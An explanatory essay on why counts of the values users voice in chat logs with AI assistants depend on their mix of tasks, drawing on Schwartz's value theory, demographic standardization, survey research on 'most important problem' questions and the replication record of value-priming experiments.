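# How the tasks people bring to AI assistants shape which values they voice

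## What it means to voice a value to an AI assistant

People mostly use AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude for tasks such as tidying up a product listing, drafting a cover letter, planning a holiday or thinking through a quarrel with a sister. While asking for help, many users mention what they care about. They want the listing to be clear, the letter to sound like them, or the holiday to bring the family together. Some companies and researchers have begun to search records of these conversations for what users value. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list the values in some 300,000 conversations with Claude. The values it found users expressing most often were "authenticity", "efficiency" and "clarity".

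A list like that reflects the requirements of people's tasks as well as their own values. Someone who asks for a clear product listing may value clarity in everything they do, or may want it only to help sell candles. Distinguishing between the two requires a few ideas from psychology and some care about what a record of conversations contains.

### Values and preferences

In psychology, a value is a broad goal that a person considers worth pursuing and uses to judge actions, people and events. Researchers who look for values in chat text often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into ten broad types, including benevolence, achievement, security, tradition and self-direction (roughly, independence of thought and action). *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) lists six features that all values share, two of which matter most here.

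First, values hold across situations. The European Social Survey (2023), whose questionnaire draws on Schwartz's theory, gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, at school, in sport, in politics, with family and with strangers. Schwartz uses this feature to distinguish values from norms and attitudes, which usually apply to particular actions, objects or situations.

People also rank their values. Nearly everyone gives some weight to both achievement and benevolence, but people differ in which they put first when the two conflict, say when a promotion would mean moving away from an ailing parent. A person's *stable priority* is the weight they give a value relative to others, across situations and over time. The psychologist Oyserman (2015) writes in *Values, Psychology of* that researchers assume values stay relatively fixed once a person has taken them on. Koo, Rashed and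 Jahanbakhsh (2026) offer some support for this assumption in *Value Faces*, citing evidence that people's scores on value questionnaires are fairly steady over the years. In the standard questionnaire, respondents read short portraits of imaginary people and rate how much they resemble each one. The answers yield a *value profile*, a set of scores for how strongly the person holds each value.

A preference is narrower than a value. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a value, which is what someone deems important, from a preference, which is what they select over something else. If an assistant offers two versions of a product title and the user takes the shorter one, the user has shown a preference about one output. The reason could be a love of plain language or a character limit on the shop's website.

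The choice alone cannot settle which. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options captures what a person chose and leaves out why. Their example is someone who puts career before relationships: the ranking looks identical whether ambition drives it or pressure from other people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, had already objected that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of values. (Tan Zhi-Xuan is an author of both papers, so they are not independent voices.)

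AI researchers often overlook this difference. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. By their count, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. The first figure is approximate, since pairs of annotators agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values. Even so, much of this literature uses "value" more loosely than Schwartz does. Chat studies also use the term loosely. Huang and colleagues accepted a user's direct statements of belief or preference as evidence of a value, without asking whether the goal would hold in any other situation.

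### Voiced, implied and unmentioned

Huang and colleagues use the example of a family reunion to show which values they count. A user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground writes that everyone should come and that the reunion should strengthen the family's bonds. The researchers count "family bonds" as one of the user's values. The user also alludes to what the two places cost, and an observer could easily guess at some concern for the poorer relatives. The researchers call this concern "economic inclusivity" and do not count it.

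"Family bonds" is a *voiced value* here, something a user explicitly says matters to them, or asks for as a good thing, in a conversation. Concern for the poorer relatives is an *implied value*, one that an observer infers from the user's choices or requests but the user does not state. Huang and colleagues left out users' implied values to respect their privacy, so the omission is not evidence of whether this user cares about relatives with less money. The boundary is also a little less clear than the example suggests, because the user does say they want everyone to come, and a different reader might take that as voicing a wish to include people, whatever the prices.

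Requests about the work itself also count as voicing values. Huang and colleagues ran the same procedure on a conversation from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, in which a user wanted better titles for artificial decorations, including a fake cream pudding cake. The user complained that a title was too long and hard to read and asked for fewer words. The model listed the user's values as "clarity, conciseness, efficiency". The user did treat these qualities as good, but the conversation offers no way to tell whether they are also goals in the rest of this person's life.

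People also hold values they don't mention. Suppose the reunion planner is devout and puts her faith above almost everything else. She has no reason to bring it up when choosing between a resort and a campground, and a careless reader of her messages could give faith a low score because it is missing. Koo and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a language model rate chats between people on Schwartz's ten values. Their scale ran from 1, for the opposite of a value, to 5, for a strong display of it, with a separate code for "no data". In pilot tests without that code, models gave artificially low ratings to values that had not come up.

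People may leave a value unspoken because they aren't thinking about it or because it seems obvious. According to Schwartz, people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions, and tend to become aware of a value when a decision brings it into conflict with another they cherish. The reunion planner may mention fairness only once she discovers that her cousins cannot afford the place her grandmother can reach. The survey researchers Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response Alternatives*, trace the omission of obvious information to a conversational norm that speakers should tell listeners what they need to know and leave out what they can take for granted. Someone planning a reunion is therefore unlikely to tell the assistant that the children should be kept safe.

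### Salience and importance

A value's *salience* is how readily it comes to mind or into speech in a given situation, which often differs from how much it matters to the person. *Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the Huang study, notes that people may stress different values when they visit elderly grandparents than when they are with friends. For example, a woman might favor spontaneity and blunt talk with her friends on Saturday, then be patient and keep to family tradition at lunch with her grandparents on Sunday, though her priorities have not changed. Someone who met her only on Sundays would take her for a traditionalist, and would become surer of it with each visit.

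In Schwartz's theory, a value influences action when it is important to the person and relevant in the context, and hence likely to be active in their mind. Oyserman writes that even a value someone personally endorses will not influence what they do if it is not salient to them at the time. Both are writing about action, but talk should work in much the same way. If it does, a person can go months without voicing their most important value while often voicing a moderately important one that is more relevant to their situation.

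Survey researchers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. A survey can ask an open question, which respondents answer in their own words, or a closed one, which they answer by choosing from a list. In one comparison that Schwarz and Hippler describe, people named security as an important feature of a job 13 percent less often when the question was open. The list reminded respondents of something they cared about but might not have thought of. Schwarz and Hippler conclude that open questions suit research into what is salient to people, and that lists are better for comparing the importance of a large set of issues.

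A conversation with an AI assistant is closer to an open-ended survey question than to one that presents a list of ten values. It is even more open than any survey, because usually no one has asked about values at all and the user just wants help with a task, such as shortening a title.

### What a chat log records

A *chat log* is the stored record of conversations between users and an AI assistant. A full log contains the messages from both sides in order, the time of each, and perhaps a code that stands for the user. Researchers can usually work out the *task context* from the text, meaning what the user is asking the assistant to do and the setting, such as work or private life. Chat logs are very good material for studying what people say during a particular task because the conversations are spontaneous, plentiful, and not steered by an interviewer.

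A voiced value is much weaker evidence about a whole person. Researchers usually have no questionnaire to compare it with, so they cannot check whether someone who often voices a value also ranks it highly. The study by Yun and colleagues is a rare exception, because its 20 participants exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month and also rated themselves on Schwartz's values. A log also omits the user's life outside the chat. Unless she mentions it, the log won't show whether the reunion planner paid her cousins' fares last year or has spoken to them since.

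The data often don't link one person's conversations to each other either. The method Huang and colleagues used reports totals for groups of conversations and withholds the attributes of individual ones. This is reasonable, since people tell assistants private things, but it means nobody can follow one user from a product listing on Monday to a family reunion on Friday. A hundred mentions of family bonds might come from a hundred people or from fewer, and the totals don't show whether any of them also voiced family bonds during other tasks. The main sample also covers a single week, and they list the absence of patterns over time among the study's limitations. These gaps make it hard to study stable priorities, which by definition span situations and time. Huang and colleagues write that conversational data alone can never fully determine underlying values.

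### Two readings of a frequent value

A value may turn up often in the logs because of the people, the tasks or the method. Clarity, for example, may be frequent because users prize it, or because many of them bring text to polish and anyone polishing text wants it to be clear. The frequency could also arise in *labelling*, the step in which a language model or a person reads each conversation and lists the values in it. Given the request "make this shorter", one labeller may list conciseness as a value and another may list nothing.

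On one reading of the evidence, the values people voice repeatedly are the ones they prioritize. Schwartz's own theory provides a decent argument for this: if values hold across situations, then over enough conversations the important ones should keep appearing, while the effects of individual tasks should average out. People also choose many of their tasks, and someone who cares little about family will not plan many reunions. Yun and colleagues lean toward this reading. They call logs of people's chats with AI one of the richest sources for inferring a person's values, because people tell chatbots about their daily actions and feelings, and Schwartz ties values to both.

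The rival reading is that repeated expression mainly reveals what the task called for. It starts from the same theory but emphasizes the condition that a value must be relevant before a person expresses it. On this reading, more conversations give a more exact picture only of the values a person voices in those kinds of tasks. Some of Yun and colleagues' participants objected when the AI's picture of them stuck too closely to what they had happened to say. People can be wrong about themselves, so the objection proves little on its own, but we would expect it if this reading were right.

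If voiced values mostly reflect a person's priorities, that person should voice much the same values in unlike tasks, and those values should rank high in their questionnaire answers. Two people with different priorities should also voice different values when both are polishing a product listing. If voiced values mostly depend on the task, the two sellers should voice similar values, and each should voice different ones when discussing a family reunion. The answer may vary by value. For example, "clarity" could depend almost entirely on the task, while "family bonds" reflects something about the person.

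## How a count of voiced values depends on the mix of tasks

The simplest way to rank a person's values from a chat log is to count the conversations in which they voice each one. The result depends partly on the person's *task mix*, the share of each kind of task in their conversations. It also depends on their *voicing rates*. A voicing rate is the share of conversations of one kind of task in which the person voices a given value. The count combines the two like this:

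$$F_v = \sum_t s_t \, r_{t,v}$$

Here $F_v$ is the frequency of value $v$, the share of all the person's conversations in which they voice it. For each kind of task $t$, $s_t$ is the share of conversations devoted to that task, and $r_{t,v}$ is the voicing rate of value $v$ in it. The frequency is the sum, over all tasks, of each task's share times its voicing rate. If every conversation has exactly one task, the shares add up to one and the formula follows from counting alone.

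Demographers use the same arithmetic for death rates. In *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, Keiding and Clayton (2014) write a population's crude death rate as the sum, over all age groups, of each group's share of the population times its death rate. They trace concern about the effect of age mix to 1844, when the actuary Neison objected to comparing districts by average age at death, on the grounds that no two districts had the same distribution of ages.

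### Ana, Ben and Cara

Suppose Ana and Ben use an assistant only for coding and personal advice. When coding, each voices efficiency in 20% of conversations and family in none. When asking for advice, each voices efficiency in 5% of conversations and family in 30%. They differ only in their mix of tasks. Coding makes up 90% of Ana's conversations and 20% of Ben's, and advice makes up the rest.

Ana's frequency for efficiency is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 5%, or 18.5%, and for family it is 0.1 × 30%, or 3%. Ben's frequency for efficiency is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%, or 8%, and for family it is 0.8 × 30%, or 24%. Efficiency therefore comes first for Ana and family for Ben, even though Ana and Ben voice each value at the same rate as each other within each kind of conversation. With these rates, the two values tie when advice makes up about 44% of the conversations.

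A third person, Cara, voices family in 60% of her advice conversations, twice the rate of the other two. Only 2% of her conversations are advice, and the rest are coding. Her frequency for family is therefore 0.02 × 60% = 1.2%, lower than Ana's. Her rates for efficiency in the table are assumed to be the same as those of the other two.

| | Coding share | Advice share | Family rate in advice | Efficiency, all conversations | Family, all conversations |
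|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 30% | 18.5% | 3% |
| Ben | 20% | 80% | 30% | 8% | 24% |
| Cara | 98% | 2% | 60% | 19.7% | 1.2% |

The demographer Kitagawa worked out how to divide such a gap into parts. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) restates the method in two steps, first changing the composition while holding the rates fixed, then changing the rates at the new composition. From Ana to Cara, the share of conversations about advice drops from 10% to 2%, which lowers the frequency for family by 2.4 points. Doubling the voicing rate then adds back only 0.6 points, because it applies to so few conversations. The whole 21-point gap between Ana and Ben comes from the task mix.

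These rates are invented, but real ones also differ a great deal between tasks. In the main sample of Huang and colleagues, the labelling model marked 70.3% of software conversations and 12.1% of creative writing conversations as "no values". These figures are only a rough guide to voicing rates, because the label covers purely technical exchanges and the instructions let the model consider strongly implied values too. In the same study, the tasks with the most conversations tagged "authenticity" were marketing content, fiction and career materials. Each of those totals is again a share times a rate, so a task could make the list because users voice authenticity readily in it or because many people bring it.

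Comparing people within a task helps, but "advice" is itself a mixture. If Cara asks mostly about her parents and Ana mostly about her career, the gap between 60% and 30% could still be an effect of task mix. Keiding and Clayton describe a similar case from the Danish statistician Westergaard, who in 1882 examined the deaths of Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. There were 341 deaths, compared with 301 expected from national death rates for men of their ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked fairly healthy. He recommended subdividing until it stops changing the result. This is a good approach for chat logs too, but only 2% of Cara's conversations are about advice, so the groups would soon be too small to compare.

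### What more conversations cannot settle

Suppose a researcher knows only that someone voices family as a value in 3% of their conversations, and only when asking for advice. That person might ask for advice in every conversation and voice family in 3% of them, or ask for advice in just 3% and voice family every time. Any share of advice conversations between 3% and 100% would also fit.

Knowing the task shares narrows the possible rates within each task. If a study reports that 10% of Ana's logged conversations are advice and that 3% of all her conversations voice family, but not which ones, the share of her advice conversations that voice family could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes splitting a mixture into its components as a problem of *partial identification*, in which the data and credible assumptions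 limit the answer to a range. A researcher who can see the task and values of each conversation can calculate the rates directly.

That works only for tasks the person has brought. If Ana had never asked for advice, her log would contain no mention of family, and her voicing rate in advice could be anything from 0 to 100%. In a mix where half her conversations were about personal matters, her overall rate of voicing family could then be anything from 0 to 50%. A researcher could fill the gap with the average rate of other users, but this assumes that people who never ask a chatbot for advice would talk like those who do. Manski argues that assumptions of this kind, which statisticians call *missing at random*, are rarely credible when researchers passively observe a population. They might fail here because people who keep family matters away from a chatbot may well talk about them differently.

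A larger log would give a more precise estimate of Ana's 18.5% for efficiency, but it would not separate the effect of her task mix from that of her priorities. The standard error is about 4 percentage points with 100 conversations and about 0.4 with 10,000. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which vanishes as a sample grows, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates the two by supposing that the researcher already knows the whole distribution behind the data and asking what they could learn even then.

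A large sample can also make a wrong answer look reliable. In spring 2021, a survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared the survey with official figures and found that by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The survey sampled people unrepresentatively, and a chat log does the same with each person's situations. In both cases, collecting more responses of the same kind shrinks the margin of error but doesn't reduce the bias.

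More conversations do improve the estimates for tasks that are rare but present. A thousand of Cara's conversations include about 20 requests for advice, so her 60% has a standard error of about 11 points. Ten thousand would include about 200 and cut the error to roughly 3.5 points, provided the researcher counts the advice conversations separately.

### Choosing a task as evidence of a priority

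A defender of the simple count can reply that the task mix is more than a nuisance, because people choose what to ask about. Perhaps Ben asks for so much personal advice because the people in his life matter to him more than his code does. If so, his 24% for family is a better guide to his priorities than his voicing rate, and setting aside his task mix discards some of the best evidence in the log.

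Even tasks at work are partly chosen, because people choose occupations. *Values at Work*, a review of research on personal values in organisations, begins with the role of values in that choice, and *Values and work environment* (2004), a study of 32 occupations, found that values matter in vocational behavior. People could also come to value what their job rewards. Either way, someone's occupation is probably weak evidence of their values.

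People's values may influence what kind of work they do, but they have much less influence on how many conversations people have with an assistant. Ana may have become a programmer because she loves building things efficiently, but her employer decides how many bugs she fixes in March. And if a bug takes ten short conversations while a decision about her mother's care takes one long one, counting conversations gives the bug ten times the weight.

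Suppose Ana has 900 coding conversations and 100 advice conversations with an assistant in one year. The next year, her employer moves its programmers to another company's assistant. She keeps using the old one for advice and an occasional script of her own, so its log for that year holds 100 advice conversations and 25 coding conversations. Advice has risen from 10% to 80% of the log, and if her voicing rates stay the same, her frequencies now match Ben's. They changed because her employer switched assistants, so they aren't evidence that her priorities changed.

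People choose their tasks more freely outside work, but they are often choosing where to go for help. Say Ben and Cara each face 40 family decisions in a year. Ben takes all 40 to the assistant, along with 10 coding questions. Cara takes two, along with 98 coding questions, and discusses the other 38 with her sister. Family decisions then make up 80% of Ben's log and 2% of Cara's. Cara might even avoid taking family decisions to the assistant because family matters so much to her, in which case caring more about family would lower its share of her log.

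Economists have long worried about inferring what people want from what they do. In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain someone's observed actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. They list five conditions that make the two more likely to differ, and at least three seem common among users of AI assistants. One is passive choice, as when the assistant opens by default inside a programmer's editor. Another is limited personal experience, since a new user may not have thought to ask about a quarrel with a sister. Third-party marketing could also matter, if advertisements present the product mainly as a tool for work.

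Task choice is therefore decent evidence of someone's priorities when they pick among tasks in their own time and would take any of them to the assistant. It is poor evidence when an employer supplies the tasks or when the person could take them elsewhere, and it is often unclear from the log which case applies. Even when the choice is informative, combining it with the voicing rate in a single frequency obscures it. Ben's frequency for family is 24% because 80% of his tasks are advice and the voicing rate in those tasks is 30%. Someone with 40% advice and a rate of 60% would also get 24%. If the mix and the rates are both evidence of priorities, it is better to report them separately.

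### The "most important problem"

Political scientists have had a similar difficulty with a much older count. In the 1930s George Gallup began asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) counted more than 450 surveys that had asked the question since 1950. Scholars often use the number of people who name an issue to measure how much it matters to the public.

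Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that this confuses importance with being a problem. People may not mention an issue they care about deeply because it is going well. In Wlezien's model, an issue's strength as an "important problem" is its importance multiplied by the degree to which it is a problem, and a person names the strongest issue. A voter who cares most about national security might therefore name unemployment in a peaceful year. Trouble in an area gives people an occasion to mention it, much as a request for advice gives Cara an occasion to mention her family.

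Wlezien tested the idea on Gallup responses from 1973 to 2000, using leading economic indicators to measure how bad the economy was and Americans' dislike of Russia to measure the foreign threat. These two measures explained about 73% of the variation over time in mentions of the economy, just under 60% for foreign affairs and 68% for everything else. When the economy worsened, people also named foreign problems less often, just as extra coding in Ana's log would lower her frequency for family even if she talked about family the same way as before.

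Wlezien treats the unexplained share of the variation as an upper limit on how much could reflect changes in importance. That seems too strong to me, because people may come to care more about the economy during a recession, and then some of the explained variation would reflect importance too. The measures are also crude. For example, the Russia series stops in 1994, and Wlezien uses its last value for the years through 2000. Still, the results make it hard to treat changes in mentions as changes in priorities.

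Yeager and colleagues asked randomly assigned groups of Americans different versions of a survey question about important problems. When they asked about the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When they asked another group which future problem would be the gravest for the whole world "if nothing is done to stop it", the figures were 10% and 25%. Two further surveys gave similar results. Because assignment was random, the groups are unlikely to have had very different priorities to begin with. The questions ask about different things, so both sets of answers can be sincere, and the researchers don't consider the traditional question flawed. But someone who saw only one set of answers would get a very incomplete idea of what Americans cared about.

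Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that changing "problem" to "issue" in the survey question barely changed the answers, which still mostly followed how bad things were. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, points to another ambiguity, since respondents may name either the issue that matters most to them or the one they think tops the national agenda. Similarly, a user who asks an AI assistant for a professional tone may be passing on what a boss expects.

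Pollsters ask everyone in a survey the same question, and they can randomly vary its wording to measure the effect. In an ordinary chat log, users bring the tasks, so Ana and Ben have in effect answered different mixes of questions.

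## Psychological experiments on when values come to mind

Cara often voices family as a value when she asks for advice and never while coding, but family may matter just as much to her at work. Psychologists have proposed a mechanism by which a lasting value can come to mind in one situation and not in another, and they have tested parts of it in experiments. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant. Most of the participants were students doing short tasks for a researcher, who usually recorded what they did and seldom what they said.

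### How a situation activates a value

Suppose a woman is choosing a care home for her father. The choice makes some of her values relevant, such as loyalty to family and perhaps thrift, but not others, such as a love of adventure. A relevant value may become *active*, meaning that it comes readily to mind, whether or not she notices. While loyalty is active, she pays more attention to information that bears on it, such as visiting hours, and gives that information more weight. A value can affect which home she picks, or what she tells whoever is helping her, only while it is active. If she spends the whole conversation comparing monthly fees, loyalty may never become active, and she may not mention it.

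In Schwartz's theory, a value affects action only if it is both relevant and important, so situations can activate values even if people's priorities are stable. A person's priority for loyalty is the weight she gives it once it is active, and the situation affects whether it becomes active. But a believer in stable values can then explain any case where a value has no visible effect by saying it wasn't active, so a real test requires researchers to activate the value themselves.

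These experiments usually use *priming*, which means showing people words or pictures linked to a concept, typically in a task presented as unrelated, and then measuring a later response. Priming works well for word recognition. People who have just seen "nurse" are generally faster to recognize "doctor" than people who have just seen "cat" (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*). Values seem to be linked in memory too. When people rated the importance of values in pairs, Schwartz's model of which values are compatible helped predict how quickly they answered (Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio, 2007, *Basic human values*). The claim that an active value changes what people go on to do is more controversial.

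### Values central to the self

Verplanken and Holland's *Motivated Decision Making* (2002) reports six studies of when values guide behavior. Priming environmental values led people to pay more attention to environmental information, give it more weight, and make greener consumer choices, for example between televisions. This happened only among people for whom environmental values were central to how they saw themselves, a property called *self-centrality*. People whose altruistic values were central donated in line with them when something made them more self-aware. Verplanken and Holland concluded that a value guides behavior only if it is both active and central to the self.

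If this is right, a situation can bring out a value someone already holds deeply but cannot give them one they lack. That would help anyone trying to infer values from chat logs. However, the researchers could only measure self-centrality, not assign it at random. People whose environmental values are central to them may also know more about energy labels, and that knowledge alone could help them act on a reminder.

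Later attempts to activate environmental values had mixed results. In a master's thesis, *The Influence of Activating Environmental Values on Recycling Attitudes and Recycling Intentions*, Hendriks (2020) describes an experiment by Hahnel and colleagues in which priming made people willing to pay more for an electric car. Hendriks adapted their method, asking 108 people to rate landscape photographs either before or after answering questions about recycling. The order did not affect their attitudes or intentions. But everyone had read at the start that the study was about the environment and recycling, so the values may have been active in both groups. Attitudes also averaged 6.2 out of 7, which left little room for an increase.

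Which values come to mind may also depend on which side of themselves people are thinking about. Verplanken, Trafimow and colleagues (2009), in *Different selves, different values*, found that when people focused on themselves while taking in values, they spontaneously grouped individualistic values separately from those about relationships. The same person could plausibly have different values in mind when writing a cover letter, which encourages them to think about what sets them apart, than when writing to a sister, which encourages them to think about the relationship.

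### Priming one value and suppressing its opposite

Schwartz arranges his ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones, such as achievement and benevolence or security and self-direction, opposite each other. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) predicted that priming a value would increase behavior that serves it and reduce behavior that serves the opposing value. They suggest that an active value changes how people see opportunities. Someone with success in mind would treat a word puzzle as a chance to do well and be slower to see a request for help as a chance to be kind.

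They analyzed data from 107 students in their fifth experiment. One group memorized and sorted achievement words such as "ambitious" and "capable", and another did the same with benevolence words such as "helpful" and "forgiving". A control group sorted names of foods. Everyone then had five minutes to find words hidden in a grid of letters. Finally, the researcher said he had run out of money and asked for unpaid volunteers for future studies.

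The achievement group scored 0.88 standard deviations higher than the control group on the puzzle, and the benevolence group volunteered 0.98 standard deviations more time than the control group. These are very large effects for a few minutes of sorting words. The achievement group also volunteered 0.60 standard deviations less time than the control group. The benevolence group found 0.37 standard deviations fewer words than the control group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07).

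Two smaller experiments compared priming security with priming self-direction. In one, 58 students worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons, and those primed with security reached for a clean pen or wipes sooner than those primed with self-direction. In the other, 60 students took a quiz and could ask to learn more about the answers. They asked about 46% of the answers they didn't know after being primed with self-direction words, 36% after neutral words and 24% after security words. In both experiments, the two primed groups differed clearly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Across the three experiments, only one of the four comparisons that tested suppression against a control group was significant at p < .05.

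An earlier experiment in the same paper measured what people said about their values, so it is closer to a chat log. The researchers showed students invented rankings attributed to their fellow students, then asked them to rank 16 other values. After seeing a ranking that put loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace first, students placed similar values an average of 2.3 places higher than in their first ranking and opposing values 2.6 places lower, while unrelated values barely moved. The students may simply have been conforming to their peers, but the importance they reported still shifted a good deal within one session.

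### What survived replication

The puzzle in the fifth experiment came from earlier work by Bargh and colleagues, who reported in *The automated will* (2001) that people primed with words about achievement did better on a similar task. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) repeated that work with 98 people and then with 66, and found no effect either time. The replication database FORRT lists no other attempt in its entry for the 2001 paper.

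These failures are typical. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of *social priming*, which is priming meant to change thoughts, attitudes or behavior. When the replication team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, and the average difference between groups was 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40). None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was *d* = 0.002.

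Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion. They combined 351 studies, found an average effect of 0.37, and reported that it held up under several corrections for unpublished failures. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is reliable when nobody knows how much selective reporting went on. Researchers may also choose to replicate findings they already doubt, which would make the field look less reliable than it is. But that would not explain why replications by the original researchers succeeded so much more often than independent ones, so the independent replications are the better guide. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports that researchers who had championed priming have largely abandoned it.

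Replication Index describes how psychologists who failed to reproduce a famous priming result published their studies as discoveries about the conditions under which it occurs. Verplanken and Holland's finding that priming works only for people whose values are central to their self-concept is also a claim about such conditions. Nothing suggests that they reinterpreted a failed study in this way, but a finding of this kind deserves an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

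The evidence that cues bring concepts to mind is stronger. Dai and colleagues list an earlier meta-analysis of how a word affects the processing of related words, which found an average effect of 0.80. In *Show Me the Money*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 4,649 participants, four of five methods of priming money activated the idea of money, but the further effects expected from earlier work did not follow. Even effects on interpretation are doubtful. *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) repeated a classic experiment on whether sentences about hostility make people see more hostility in others. One measure moved slightly in the predicted direction and the other moved slightly in the opposite direction.

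The failures undermine the idea that a value activated in one task carries over into the next, or pushes its opposite out of mind. They are weaker evidence against the idea that tasks shape which values people voice. In a priming experiment, the cue is meant to influence a separate task. When someone asks an assistant about a care home for their father, the father is the topic, so we would expect them to mention family even without a theory of priming.

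### Effects on what people say

One experiment did measure people's own words. Sanderson and McQuilkin's *Summary of published research*, a table compiled for charities, describes a 2005 study by Brewer and Gross of 165 students in the United States. Some read an argument that school vouchers promote equality, some read that vouchers damage it, some read both, and a control group read neither. All then listed whatever came to mind about vouchers. Those who read about equality used words like "equal" and "inequality" more often, whichever side the argument took, and most of all when they read both. But their answers to a closed question about whether they favored vouchers did not change.

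The students may just have been repeating a word they had seen a minute before. That would still matter for chat logs, because users paste in job advertisements and employers' style guides and read the assistant's replies. Someone who writes that a cover letter should show "integrity" may have taken the word from the advertisement.

The Common Cause Foundation (2021) selected people who gave relatively high importance to *extrinsic* values, such as wealth and status. It primed some of them with those values and others with *intrinsic* values, such as care for others, then interviewed them all about social and environmental problems. The two groups talked about the problems differently. The foundation argues that a brief prime could hardly have changed values formed over many years, so it must have engaged values the participants already held. This interpretation is sensible, but the foundation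 campaigns for intrinsic values, and an interviewer can easily steer a conversation without meaning to.

### Strong situations

Psychologists call a situation *strong* when it makes clear how everyone should behave and so leaves little room for individual differences. A red traffic light is a strong situation. People with very different values stop at it, so their stopping reveals little about what they value. A free afternoon is a weak situation because people can choose how to spend it.

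Sanderson and McQuilkin also describe a 2004 experiment by Liberman and colleagues that comes close to this. People played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Some were told it was called the Community Game and others the Wall Street Game. Those playing the Community Game cooperated significantly more. Predictions about how individual players would behave were useless, and so were ratings of their character. The name was a plain cue to the kind of game they were in, much as "product listing" is a plain cue to the kind of writing a user should ask for.

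The same table includes a study in which a cue made people more alike. Israeli students who identified strongly with their nation usually expressed different political views from those who identified weakly. After the researchers flashed the national flag on a screen for 16 milliseconds, the two groups gave similar answers. The replication record gives us reason to doubt results like this one, which came from 53 students and an invisible cue. In Verplanken and Holland's work, by contrast, a cue made people with different values behave less alike. Logs could help us learn whether a task widens or narrows the differences between people.

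### Norms and routine

Some values are hard to see in behavior because nearly everyone acts on them. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they did common things that express those values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behavior; universalism, self-direction, hedonism and power moderately; and benevolence, security, conformity and achievement only marginally. They suggest that social norms explain the difference. Most people, including those who care little about benevolence, help a friend move house because friends are expected to help.

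That explanation is still unsettled. Later research in four countries found that the link between values and behavior was no weaker for common behaviors than for rare ones. It also found no difference in the link by how important the value was to the person. Lee, Bardi and colleagues argue in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that the link is stronger among people who give the value more importance.

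People also leave out what they expect the listener to take for granted, so some of their most widely shared values could be among the least voiced. This might help explain why "authenticity" tops the list in the study by Huang and colleagues. Users can assume that an assistant will spell correctly, but they may not trust it to write a letter that sounds like them, so they have to ask for that.

Routine has a similar effect. Someone who fixes the same kind of bug every morning has no need to consider why it matters, and may type only the error message. By contrast, someone asking for help with a letter opposing a library's closure is doing something *value-expressive*, meaning that its main point is to stand up for something they care about. Even then, the act may not show which value they hold, since the letter could come from a love of learning, concern for poorer neighbors or attachment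 to an old building. Maio and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their experiments, where the behavior they measured could have served values other than the ones they primed.

### Predictions for conversations with an assistant

A log that links each user's conversations can show whether the same person voices different values in different tasks, but it would be surprising if they didn't. Differences between people doing the same task are more informative.

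If self-centrality matters, Cara should keep voicing family more often than Ana when both ask about similar problems. A researcher could split each user's advice conversations into two halves and check whether those who voice family often in one half also do so in the other. Because some people are more talkative, the researcher should compare how often each person voices family with how often they voice other values. A positive result would show a lasting difference in what people voice, but showing that it comes from self-centrality would require a separate measure of self-centrality, such as a questionnaire.

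Strong situations should shrink these differences, so users should vary less when they shorten product titles than when they plan reunions. Researchers can test this with logs too, but if 98% of users voice clarity in a task, there is hardly any room for them to differ, whatever the reason for that high rate.

The suppression effect is harder to test. If an active value makes people less likely to think of its opposite, users who voice achievement should voice benevolence less often than others doing the same task. But conflict tends to make people notice their values, so someone choosing between a promotion and caring for an ailing parent will probably voice both. Researchers would have to separate dilemmas from tasks with a single goal, and a null result in the dilemmas could mean that the two effects had canceled out.

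Carry-over from one task to another is easier to look for, because logs record the time of each message. If activation persists, a user who has just spent an hour making code efficient should voice efficiency more often in an unrelated conversation five minutes later than in one the next day. Given the replication record, the difference will probably be close to zero. Even a clear difference might only reflect that the user was in a hurry during both the coding and the conversation soon after it.

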